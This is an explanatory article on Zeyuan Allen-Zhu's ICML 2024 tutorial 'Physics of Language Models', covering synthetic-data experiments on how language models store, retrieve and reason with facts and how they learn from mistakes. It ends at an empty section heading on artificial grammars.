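# Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's ICML 2024 Tutorial on the Physics of Language Models

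## What was the tutorial, and why did it call its subject physics?

"Physics of Language Models" is a series of research papers about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers train many small models on artificial text, so they know exactly what it contains, and then examine what the models have learned. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, then a research scientist at Meta's FAIR laboratory, presented the series as one program in a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on 22 July 2024. The conference ran in Vienna from 21 to 27 July, according to AIhub's *What’s on the programme at #ICML2024?* (2024), and ICML's schedule lists the tutorial from 3:30 to 5:30 p.m. At the same time, Lintang Sutawika and Hailey Schoelkopf taught a tutorial on the pitfalls of testing language models with benchmarks. Allen-Zhu's more drastic response to the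 same problem was to set benchmarks aside and build his own training data.

Allen-Zhu has a bachelor's degree in physics from Tsinghua University and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT, according to a speaker biography from Yale FDS, Yale's data-science institute. The biography also lists a post at Microsoft Research, where he worked on the mathematics of deep learning. His main co-author was Yuanzhi Li, of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI. Li (2023) had already presented the work on stored facts under the series' title, *Physics of Language Models*, at a Harvard seminar on 18 October. Tian Ye, of Carnegie Mellon University and FAIR, and Zicheng Xu, of FAIR, joined them for the work on reasoning. The project's web page credits the concept to Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu.

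The official abstract, ICML's *Physics of Language Models*, numbers the parts as language structure, reasoning and knowledge. Liben Chen's *Summary of Allen-Zhu’s ICML 2024 Tutorial on Physics of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that the talk covered them in reverse order. Some of the material was new to the audience. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and indexes papers, dates the paper on grammar and the three on knowledge between May 2023 and April 2024. The first reasoning paper, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1 (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), reached the preprint server arXiv only on 29 July, a week after the talk. Chen warned readers that some of the findings had not yet been peer reviewed.

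### Pretraining, fine-tuning and probing

A language model takes text, split into word-pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, while large commercial models have many billions. GPT-2 is an older OpenAI design that the series uses in a slightly modernized form.

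In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the parameters start with random values. A training program runs through a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts them to give the token that comes next a higher probability. Fine-tuning comes later, is much shorter, and applies the same procedure to examples of a particular task, such as questions paired with answers.

One experiment in the series shows why the difference between the two stages matters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, and tested it on questions about the other half. The training data included a biography of everyone in the test but no questions about them, so the model could answer correctly only by drawing on the biographies or by guessing. For comparison, they also tried "mixed training",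 in which the questions about the first half appear alongside the biographies from the start.

Probing examines a model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes at each token as it processes text. Chen explains the technique with the sentence "Anya was born on July 28 and later worked at Microsoft." After "later worked at", the internal state must carry some information about the employer, since the model is about to predict the employer's name. To find out whether the state already carries this information at "Anya", researchers collect the internal states at that position for many people and train a simple classifier to identify each person's employer from those states alone. If the classifier succeeds on people it was not trained on, the model has linked the employer to the person's name.

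The classifier has to be simple, because an elaborate one might work out the answer by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore use linear or nearly linear probes, which do little more than take weighted sums. Even a good probe can show only that the internal state contains a piece of information, and a separate argument is needed to show that the model uses it.

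### The four steps

Sengupta and Chakraborty took their Indian Institute of Technology Delhi course slides, *Physics of LLMs*, almost entirely from Allen-Zhu's videos. The slides describe the method in four steps.

The first is to divide "intelligence" into building blocks and study each alone. These blocks include structure (the grammar of a language), knowledge (stored facts) and reasoning (working through several dependent steps to an answer).

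Next, a program generates synthetic data for each block by fixed rules. For knowledge, it picks details such as a birthday, university and employer for each invented person and inserts them into sentence templates, so the experimenters know how much information the text contains. For reasoning, a generator called iGSM creates a network of interdependent quantities and writes it out as a school arithmetic problem. The experimenters can then increase the amount of data or its difficulty without changing anything else.

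The third step is to train many models, changing one factor each time. This is practical because the models are small, at around 100 million parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a blog post published that September, gives an example. GPT-2 and LLaMA, Meta's family of openly available models, differ in seven design features, and in one setting GPT-2 stored more facts. Allen-Zhu and Li switched the features one at a time and traced the gap to a single component. Nobody could do this by comparing two finished models, because their training data would differ too.

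Probing, the fourth step, is meant to explain the results of the other three. In the abstract, Allen-Zhu promises "universal laws of all LLMs" and practical advice on model design, data preparation and training.

### Why "physics"?

None of this involves forces or particles. The word stands for a style of inquiry, and Allen-Zhu explained it by contrast with two others.

One is ethology, the science of animal behavior. According to slides that Sengupta and Chakraborty reproduce from a video about the first knowledge paper, researchers who study finished models "treat LLMs as monkeys", putting them in different surroundings and watching what they do. The slides list some advantages of this approach. Anyone can do it, it works on the largest models, and it has produced real insights, including the value of chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. But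 the results are hard to interpret, because a finding about one model may not hold for another, and the researchers neither control the training data nor see the model's inner workings. When a chatbot wrongly answers whether Joe Biden's birth year is odd, as GPT-4 did in November 2023, it may never have stored the year, may have stored it in a form it cannot retrieve, or may have retrieved it and then failed at the simple step of classifying it. A correct answer is just as hard to interpret, because the training text may have contained that exact question.

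Allen-Zhu also contrasts the physics approach with mathematical learning theory, which proves theorems about what a learning system can achieve. That theory is rigorous, but according to the slides, its assumptions are too idealistic, it can handle only shallow networks, and it rarely connects with practice.

"Physics" here means studying models through controlled experiments, a middle ground between proving theorems and running uncontrolled experiments. Allen-Zhu stated the analogy most clearly after the tutorial, in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (2025), a paper on model design. He compared synthetic tasks to frictionless planes and vacuum chambers, which reveal basic principles by removing everything that obscures them, and to Galileo's experiment at the tower of Pisa. Bubeck used the word similarly in *Physics of AI*, a Microsoft Research talk in which he proposed a science of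 deep learning built on controlled experiments and simple mathematical models, without insisting on full rigor.

The project page also uses an analogy from astronomy, in which Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Johannes Kepler found regularities in the records, and Isaac Newton explained them. Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, uses the same sequence to argue that AI research has barely left Brahe's stage and that it is too early to talk about its "Newtonian mechanics". The tutorial's laws are closest to Kepler's because they are regularities that recur across many experiments. Probing partly explains them, but there is no deeper theory from which they can be derived.

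Ignoring friction worked for Galileo's successors because friction is a separate effect that they could add back later. The analogy is weak here because grammar, knowledge and reasoning may not be as separable in a language model, and experiments that study each one alone cannot show whether they are.

### How good is the case against benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The most important one here is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The series makes two main criticisms of such tests.

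The first is contamination. The training data may contain the test questions or close variants of them, so a high score could reflect memory. Ye and colleagues point out that a model may have seen the same problem with different numbers even if the exact text never leaked. Filtering the data does not reliably prevent this. Allen-Zhu and Li observe that a filter for a question about Lincoln's birthplace could miss a more complicated version in French, or one in broken English.

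Later work supports the concern that contamination checks can miss paraphrased or translated test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a filter that searches the training data for runs of eight tokens shared with a test question, and acknowledges that it will not find paraphrases or translations. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) tested the effect of translation directly by fine-tuning four models on Arabic translations of benchmark questions and then testing them on the English originals. Scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, went up, while two standard methods of detecting contamination gave weak or inconsistent signals. Deliberate exposure in fine-tuning may not resemble an accidental leak in pretraining, but the experiment shows that translated test questions can raise scores without being reliably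 detected.

How much contamination matters depends on how the score is used. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions and found that contamination raised scores fairly evenly. The ranking mostly held, so the scores can still help someone choose between two models. A drop in score after rewording does not by itself prove memorization. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording shifts results in both directions, which memorization alone cannot explain, so some apparent contamination may be sensitivity to phrasing.

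The second complaint is that a single score mixes several skills and measures none of them on a known scale. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) give an example in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 63.6% on a benchmark of world knowledge, and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 48.9%. These scores don't show whether the model ten times larger holds only 1.3 times as much knowledge, because nobody knows how many facts a percentage point represents. Noise is a further problem for small laboratories. Allen-Zhu reports that in models of 1.3 billion parameters, changing the random starting values or the order of the data can move accuracy by 2 to 4%, which is enough to hide the 2% gains that often decide a comparison between designs.

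Psychologists call this problem construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Synthetic training data is one way to deal with it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) instead fits a statistical model to a large set of leaderboard results to extract underlying capabilities. Its estimates predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks better than estimates based only on a language model's size and training. So benchmark scores hold more information than the tutorial's framing suggests.

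They cannot show the cause. The series makes a strong argument that someone has to control the training data to find out whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it, and which feature of the training made the difference. Ye and colleagues could certify that their test problems were not in the training data, which no developer of a model trained on the internet can do. They reduced every arithmetic problem to a template without its particular numbers and names, then used a numerical code to divide the templates between training and test so that none appeared in both. They also trained models on problems of at most 21 operations and tested them on problems of 28 or more.

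Because the experimenter decides what the artificial world contains, it can lack important features of the real one. In the basic biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, the program draws nearly every attribute independently, with all values equally likely. The only exception is the city of work, which depends on the employer. In real life, a person's birthplace makes some universities more likely than others, and a model trained on real text can exploit such correlations, for better or worse. Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model rewrite the biographies in more natural prose, but this did not add correlations between the facts. Their definition of knowledge is also narrow. In their capacity paper, a piece of knowledge is a name, an attribute and a value, such as a country, its capital and the city's name. This definition covers many quiz questions but leaves out explanations, skills and anything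 in dispute.

The arithmetic problems are also simple. Ye and colleagues removed common sense, such as knowing that a burning candle gets shorter, and kept the calculations easy by using only whole numbers from 0 to 22. These choices make sense for isolating logical dependency, but success on iGSM is evidence about "reasoning" only to the extent that iGSM captures what people mean by the word. This is the same question the series raises about benchmarks. Ye and colleagues seem aware of it. They "refrain from overstating that our findings directly apply to foundation models like GPT-4", which is much more modest than the universal laws in the tutorial's abstract.

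## What did it say about how models store and use facts?

The series makes its boldest universal claims about knowledge. According to Chen's summary, this part of the talk covered extraction (answering a question about a fact the model saw only in another form), manipulation (doing something simple with a stored fact) and compression (how many facts a model of a given size can store). Allen-Zhu and Li wrote a separate paper on each.

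### Getting a fact back out

In the basic version of the 100,000 invented biographies, each person has one biography of six sentences. The sentences give the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, always in that order, and the person's name appears only once, at the start.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li first tried mixed training, with questions in the data from the start, and the model answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly. When they pretrained a model on the biographies alone and fine-tuned it on the questions afterwards, accuracy fell to 9.7%. Even that figure overstates how well the model could retrieve facts. It got a third of the birth dates right, but these come straight after the name in the biographies, and always answering "New York" would get about 14% of the work cities right.

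The model had memorized the text. It predicted the first token of each detail in a biography with over 99% accuracy. It had also learned what the questions meant, since it could answer them about the people in the fine-tuning set. Using a larger model and training it longer did not help. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

Knowledge augmentation did help. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person five biographies, each with new wording and a new sentence order, accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 96.6%. Five wordings in a fixed order gave only 41%, while the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70%. A single biography per person, with its sentences in random order, gave 4.4%, slightly worse than the basic version. Evidently the model must be trained on several descriptions of the same person, and variety between people is not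 enough.

Probing suggests why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe placed after the name identified the employer about 2% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy stayed that low until the word just before the employer, then jumped to almost 100%. So the model had learned something closer to "a person born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton who studied Communications at MIT works at Meta", rather than "Anya works at Meta". That rule reproduces the biography perfectly, because the other details always come before the employer. It doesn't help answer "Which company did Anya work for?", which gives only a name.

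With five shuffled biographies, the details before the employer vary, and only the name is always present. The probe could then predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the biography. Allen-Zhu and Li also built a second probe that used only the name, and its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions across many versions of the data. This is a correlation, but it is persuasive because they had changed only the biographies.

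Few people have five biographies on the internet, so Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to a group of 100,000 people with one each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the others rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Probing showed that the facts about them were now attached to their names too. The model seems to learn a general way of storing biographical facts from the celebrities and apply it to everyone. But the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the celebrities with WikiBook, a general dataset. Well-covered facts in the training data may therefore do little for rare facts that come in a different format.

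The tutorial's first piece of advice is to rewrite important but rare facts in many forms before pretraining. A small model can do this, since rewriting doesn't require knowledge of the facts, and even shuffling sentences helps. The added variety doesn't use up storage capacity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, models trained on constantly varied biographies stored slightly more knowledge than models trained on one fixed version 1,000 times, apparently because the latter wasted capacity on memorizing sentence structure.

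The second is to include question-and-answer data during pretraining instead of saving it all for fine-tuning. The evidence for this is weaker. In the main mixed-training experiment, 80% of the entries were questions and answers, while LLaMA drew only about 2% of its training tokens from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, so a realistic share might help much less. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the model first learned facts from the answers and only later connected them to the biographies, which they compare to a student who studies to pass the test.

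### Using a fact

A model that can state a fact may still be unable to use it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that could give almost everyone's birth month and 98% of people's majors. They fine-tuned these models on simple questions about those facts, then tested them on people the questions hadn't covered. For questions about majors, they gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99.

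Some models had to answer at once. Others used a short chain of thought, writing the stored fact first ("October") and then the answer. These are the results with questions about 50,000 people in the fine-tuning data:

| Question | Guessing | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was A born in a later month than B? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
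| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Without chain of thought, the models learned to classify birth months as odd or even, but only very slowly. Sorting twelve months should take a handful of examples, but the model reached 60% accuracy with 2,500 people in the training data and needed 50,000 to reach 95%. When comparing majors, the models did about as well as guessing. Accounts of this work tend to oversimplify these results. For example, Leon Ericsson's blog post, *Physics of Language Models*, puts accuracy without chain of thought at 50%, which is about right for majors but wrong for birth months.

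The paper overstates how poorly the models compared majors. It describes their accuracy as barely better than guessing even after 2.5 million examples, but its detailed results for that experiment, which used a larger model and 5 million biographies, put accuracy at about 70%. Accuracy at calculating the difference between two luckiness scores did stay close to chance, at between 1% and 4%. Some operations therefore need a very large number of examples, and for others no amount of training that Allen-Zhu and Li tried was enough.

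Training on a mix of answers with and without chain of thought hardly improved the models' accuracy when they had to answer immediately. Even when no calculation was needed, a model that could recite a full birth date sometimes could not give the year alone. Its training text always put the year after the month and day, so it had to write those first. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing out the sum, so arithmetic is not the problem. Those numbers are in the question, whereas a model has to retrieve a birth month from its parameters before using it.

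### Looking up a fact in reverse

The most absolute claim in the series is about reverse lookup, which means finding a person's name from facts about them. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model all six facts and asked only for the first name. Accuracy was near zero with both mixed training and fine-tuning. It remained near zero when each person had five shuffled biographies that repeated the full name in every sentence. Larger models and datasets did not help. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some facts before the name.

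This happens because the model learns to predict what comes next in pretraining. A text that begins with a name trains it to go from the name to the facts, but not from the facts to the name. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found the same effect at about the same time and called it the "reversal curse".

Real models had the same weakness in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible, where verses are numbered. It could recall a verse's number, subtract one and recite the verse with that number, which turns a reverse lookup into two forward ones. So Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents. They also suggest rewriting some training text in reverse order, or letting the model search documents instead of relying on its memory.

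### Do current models still fail?

The GPT-4 scores that went with the tutorial came from tests Allen-Zhu and Li ran between June and September 2023. In May 2024 they rechecked only individual examples. They chose 4,779 people from Wikipedia whose birth dates GPT-4 could state, and told it to answer yes or no without explanation. When asked whether a person was born in an even month, GPT-4 scored 50.7%, according to Ericsson's post. When asked which of two people was born earlier, it scored 71.1% for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910, where guessing would have scored 54.5%.

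Allen-Zhu and Li proposed using such questions as a Turing test to tell people from machines. According to Ericsson, the series also raises the question of whether the problem would still affect GPT-6 and Llama-5. In their paper, Allen-Zhu and Li call the weakness "inherent" to language models and say that making the models bigger may not fix it.

Later tests contradict the strong form of that claim. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes tests in which models must combine facts they already know and answer immediately. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall the age and then use it to recall the element, which is arguably harder than deciding whether a month is even. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly.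 Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5, so the ability does not always improve with each release.

How a model learned facts may matter as much as which model it is. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on invented facts, so the models could not have seen the answers before. Without chain of thought, the models could not combine two invented facts. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they had already learned. The first result fits the tutorial's account well, but the second makes it hard to treat that account as a universal law.

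A language model can sometimes use a stored fact without writing it down. The tutorial was wrong if it meant that no model ever would, but right that this is much harder for models than it looks. It is still worth having a model write out the intermediate fact if it misses 40% of two-step questions. Neither of the later tests covers reverse lookup, where the explanation based on the order of the training text does not depend on a model's size.

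### How many facts fit in a model?

For the third result, Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so identifying one of *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits. The invented birth dates are drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which gives 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible dates. Each birth date therefore contains log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, however many words a biography uses to state it.

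The other details work the same way. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, lists 200 birth cities (7.6 bits), 300 universities (8.2), 100 majors (6.6) and 263 employers (8.0), and the choice of pronoun adds one bit. The city of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. The total is about 47.6 bits per person. The model must also learn which names exist. If 10 million people's names are drawn from 160 million possible names, this adds roughly 4 bits per person, so the whole dataset holds about 516 million bits.

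The measurement gives partial credit when a model knows a fact only partly. A model that gives the correct birth date a probability of 1 gets the full 16 bits. It gets 15 if that probability is one half, and none if it gives all 67,200 dates equal probability. Adding up these bits and dividing by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter. Filler such as "received mentorship and guidance from" doesn't count toward the total.

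Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of between 1 million and 500 million parameters on up to 10 million biographies. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models at every scale stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. The ratio did not depend on whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the dataset of 10 million people takes about 258 million parameters.

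Capacity stayed at 2 bits per parameter when the researchers rounded each parameter to 8 bits after training, so retrievable facts took up a quarter of the compressed model's space. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The researchers used the 2-bit rule to predict that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This prediction is much less secure than the rule itself. They estimate that those sources contain at most 20.5 billion words and "believe" these hold fewer than 14 billion bits, or under 0.7 bits per word. Nobody has measured the bits per word in those sources as the researchers measured the information in the biographies. The prediction also assumes that the model is exposed to every fact about 1,000 times, and that the rule holds for a model 14 times larger than the largest in the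 main experiments.

### Gated layers, junk data and web addresses

GPT-2 and LLaMA stored about the same number of facts when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, LLaMA's capacity was 1.3 times lower, even with the best training settings the researchers could find. Both models contain feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal state separately. LLaMA uses a "gated" version, which computes two sets of numbers from that state and multiplies them together. Replacing the gated layers with ordinary ones noticeably improved the larger LLaMA models. Allen-Zhu and Li think gated layers are less stable in training and so take longer to learn.

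The experiment measures only the storage of facts, so gated layers may still have advantages elsewhere. It also shows how an ordinary benchmark could miss their slower learning of rare facts, since the difference doesn't appear for facts that are repeated often.

Real training data also contains a lot of junk, text that is not worth remembering. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training text biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared at most once. The model could learn almost nothing about them, but their presence cut its capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20 when each useful fact appeared 100 times. Longer training reduced the drop to a factor of 3 at 300 appearances and 1.3 at 1,000. When the junk instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, capacity for the useful facts did not change.

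Their remedy was to put a special token at the start of every useful biography, which reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. When each biography appeared 300 times, the loss disappeared. The model learned during training to prioritize text with this token, without being given any information about what the token meant. Chen's summary confirms that Allen-Zhu recommended a version of this at the tutorial. He advised putting the web domain, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each piece of training text so that the model will learn which sites to prioritize.

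The experiment differs greatly from training on real web data. Its invented junk looks exactly like the useful text, so only the label separates them. A real model can already tell an encyclopedia article from a list of product codes by its style, so a label adds less. The experimental label was also perfectly reliable, whereas many real websites mix valuable pages with worthless ones. The twentyfold loss and its near-complete repair are therefore evidence that labels can work, more than a forecast of how much they will help.

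## What did it say about how models reason and learn grammar?

The knowledge experiments test what a model has stored. Allen-Zhu's group tested reasoning with arithmetic problems that include almost all the information needed to solve them, so a wrong answer points to a failure in reasoning. The part on language structure used artificial grammars. In the ICML abstract, Allen-Zhu promised that probing would help explain the "hidden mental processes" of models. Most of the argument over these two parts is about whether it did.

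### A small arithmetic problem

Chen explains the reasoning data with a word problem about fruit prices. An apple costs 10 dollars, a peach costs as much as two apples, and two bananas cost as much as three peaches. How much does a banana cost? Suppose the problem also includes a pear that costs a dollar more than a peach.

The price of a banana depends on the price of a peach, which depends on the price of an apple. So the solution starts with the apple at 10 dollars, then the peach at 20, then the banana at 60 ÷ 2 = 30. It can't start with the banana, because that price can't be calculated without the peach's. The price of a pear also depends on the peach, but the answer doesn't require it, so calculating it would add an unnecessary step.

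The iGSM generator starts with a random network of dependencies and turns it into text. It then shuffles the sentences and picks a quantity to ask about. The problems concern things like backpacks in a school's classrooms, and they leave some dependencies unstated. For example, to count a school's backpacks, the model must multiply the number of film studios by the number of backpacks in each, and must have learned that daypacks and messenger bags are both backpacks.

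All calculations are modulo 23, which means only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept. So 12 + 20 makes 9, and the banana would cost 7. This keeps the numbers small even in long problems, and each step combines only two of them, so a multiplication error is unlikely to be mistaken for a reasoning error. Ye and colleagues note in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1, that even GPT-4 could get 3 × (4 + 10) + 12 × (5 + 6) wrong without a calculator.

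The number of operations in the solution measures a problem's difficulty. Problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion solution patterns, even ignoring the names and numbers, far too many for a small model to memorize. In 2024, GPT-4 could not solve problems with more than 10 operations, even though Ye and colleagues showed it worked examples and simplified the arithmetic further.

### Longer problems than any in training

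Ye and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of about 100 million parameters on these problems and nothing else. Some models saw problems of up to 15 operations and others saw up to 21. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. These are the results when the question came at the end of the problem, as listed in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2:

| Training problems | Longest length in training | Longer | Longest length tested |
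|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 operations | 99.1% (15 operations) | 92.0% (20) | 77.7% (23) |
| Up to 21 operations | 99.4% (21 operations) | 94.9% (28) | 84.0% (32) |

The models wrote longer solutions than any they had seen before, so they must have learned some kind of procedure. The procedure was imperfect, since their accuracy fell steadily as the problems grew, whereas a simple program that followed the dependencies would get every problem right at any length.

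The models' solutions were also as short as possible, with almost no unneeded quantities, except in a test where the researchers generated a problem and then switched the question to a different quantity. On the harder version of this test, the models calculated about one unneeded quantity for every two or three problems.

### Does the model plan before it writes?

A person solving the fruit problem might work backwards from the banana and jot down what is needed. The model writes nothing before its first step, yet it leaves out the pear. Ye and colleagues conclude that it plans the solution internally, and they looked for the plan with six probes. Three of them matter most here:

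- Is a quantity needed for the answer? The peach is, and the pear is not.
- Does one quantity depend on another? The pear depends on the apple, by way of the peach.
- Can the model calculate a quantity next? Once it has the apple, it can calculate the peach but not the banana.

For each probe, the researchers cut the text off at a chosen point, added the name of a quantity, and trained a linear classifier on the model's final internal state. They also allowed a small adjustment to how the model represents its input. Because this makes the probe somewhat more powerful, they ran it on a model with random parameters for comparison. It did much worse there, so the information must come mostly from the model's training.

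Before the model wrote the first word of a solution, the probe for needed quantities was 99.6% accurate on problems of 21 operations and 95.5% accurate on problems of 32. The other two probes were about 99% accurate. These are the probes' scores, and a probe can find information that a model never uses. Ericsson instead describes them as scores achieved by the models, "demonstrating a complete understanding" of the dependencies.

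Ye and colleagues answer this objection by showing that the probe and the model tend to make the same mistakes. In the test with switched questions, the probe for needed quantities was right about 90% of the time on the harder problems, but only about 20% of the time for the unneeded quantities that the model later calculated. So when the model wasted a step on the pear, the probe had usually marked the pear as needed before the solution began.

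This makes it much less likely that the probe is picking up an irrelevant by-product, but it does not prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. Some problems may be confusing, which could affect the probe and the solution separately. A direct test would alter the internal state to mark the pear as needed, then check whether the model calculates it. None of the paper's eight results comes from such an experiment.

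The objection is weaker for needed quantities, because the model's behavior already shows that it somehow distinguishes them from unneeded ones. It could do this by deciding on one step at a time, but the probing suggests that the whole list of needed quantities is available from the start.

It applies more strongly to the paper's most ambitious claim. The dependency probe worked just as well on quantities irrelevant to the answer, even before the model had seen the question. Ye and colleagues call this a "level-2" skill that people don't use, and "a preliminary signal of where the G in AGI can come from" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). But the model can write its solution without knowing these extra dependencies, so its output can't confirm the probe's result. A more modest explanation is that the model is preparing for the question. When the question comes last, any quantity might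 matter, so it makes sense to work out all the dependencies while reading. The probe still worked when the question came first, but the sentences were in random order, so the model often could not tell which ones mattered until it had read the rest.

### Why depth matters

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and designers can use the same number of parameters for more layers or for wider ones. The choice made no difference to storing facts, but it affected how well models solved iGSM problems. On problems of 32 operations, a model with 20 narrow layers got 87.4% right, while a model with four wide layers and about twice as many parameters got 27.3%. A model with eight layers got 82.2%, so most of the improvement came between four and eight layers.

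Probing each layer separately suggests a reason. Early layers identified needed quantities close to the question, such as the peach, and later layers identified ones further back, such as the apple. The model seems to trace the dependencies backwards through its layers. Writing out the steps doesn't remove the need for this search, because the model has to choose its first step before it has written anything. Ye and colleagues add that training on solutions that spelled out the backward search would reduce the need for depth, and that one layer may handle more than one link in the chain.

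In slides for a 2025 conference, they say the result refutes OpenAI's scaling law, according to which "only size matters". That claim is too strong, because both findings can be true. OpenAI's researchers measured how well models predict general text, and the paper points out that mathematics makes up so little of such text that the effect of depth might not show.

### Learning from mistakes

Part 2.2 appeared in late August 2024, a month after the tutorial, but Allen-Zhu probably covered it there. According to a footnote in the 2025 conference version, the tutorial presented the first six papers in the series, which would include Part 2.2 if they are counted by part number. Chen's summary doesn't mention Part 2.2, so it may have received little time.

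The most common error on iGSM is to start calculating a quantity too early, such as the banana before the peach. Once the model has written "Define banana as", it cannot undo this. In about 60% of these cases, the probe for what the model could calculate next detected the error right after the model had named the quantity. Ye and colleagues call this "regret". They suggest that the model considers many quantities before it names one, and can check that single quantity more carefully afterwards.

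The first remedy used the probe as an error detector. Whenever the probe detected a mistake, the program deleted the sentence and let the model try again. According to the slides, accuracy on problems of 23 operations rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have added 7 percentage points. Detecting a mistake evidently does not help the model generate a better replacement.

Retry data worked much better. Before each step in the training solutions, the generator had a fixed probability of inserting a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a special marker meaning "go back". For example, a solution to the fruit problem might start to define the banana, give the marker, and then define the apple. The total amount of training text stayed the same, so models with more mistakes in their data were trained on fewer problems.

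| Chance of an inserted mistake | Accuracy at 23 operations | Accuracy at 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 93.9% |

This training did not lead the model to make mistakes often. With a mistake rate of 20%, it went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step was still the most likely continuation at every point, and the mistakes were spread over many different wrong quantities. Excluding the mistakes from the training objective, so that the model was never trained to predict them, made little difference to accuracy.

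Ye and colleagues conclude that models have to learn correction in pretraining. They took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on retry data with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of additional ones. With a 20% rate of mistakes in the retry data, average accuracy across all their tests rose from 91.8% to 92.9% at best, and the smallest LoRA versions made the model worse. Pretraining on retry data gave 96.2%. They conjecture that recovering from a mistake requires the model to revise its internal calculations, which takes larger changes than LoRA can make.

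But fine-tuning all the parameters on the same data gave 96.9%. Ye and colleagues discount this because it took as much retry data as pretraining had, on top of the original training, and so was really more pretraining. That is a fair point about how much training it took. But it also means the experiment shows only that a small adjustment was not enough and that late training was enough when there was a lot of it, not that correction must come first. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu later extended the advice to reasoning examples in general, which he wants in pretraining from early on.

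Real training text rarely contains mistakes followed immediately by corrections, since writers delete their errors. So the researchers also tried fake mistakes, made by copying the name of a quantity from a later step in a correct solution, which requires no understanding of the problem. At a rate of 20%, fake mistakes raised accuracy on problems of 23 operations to 91.0%, nearly as much as real mistakes did. At 50%, accuracy fell to 61.1%. Some of the fake mistakes were valid steps, and at that rate the model was probably learning to abandon them. The paper's claim "the more mistakes the better" therefore holds only for real mistakes.

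Perfect retry data is possible in iGSM because the generator inserts the errors itself, and they are all of one kind. Outside iGSM, a model may misread a sentence or rely on a false belief, and recognizing the error can be harder than correcting it. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o a puzzle about the weights of nested boxes, and it overlooked one box. It found the missing box when told that its answer was wrong, but when asked instead to check the faulty line against the problem, it answered that the line was correct. The researchers do not claim that iGSM retry data would itself improve commercial models. They suggest having a language model add similar mistakes to ordinary mathematical text, which they lacked the computing power to try.

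### Artificial grammars

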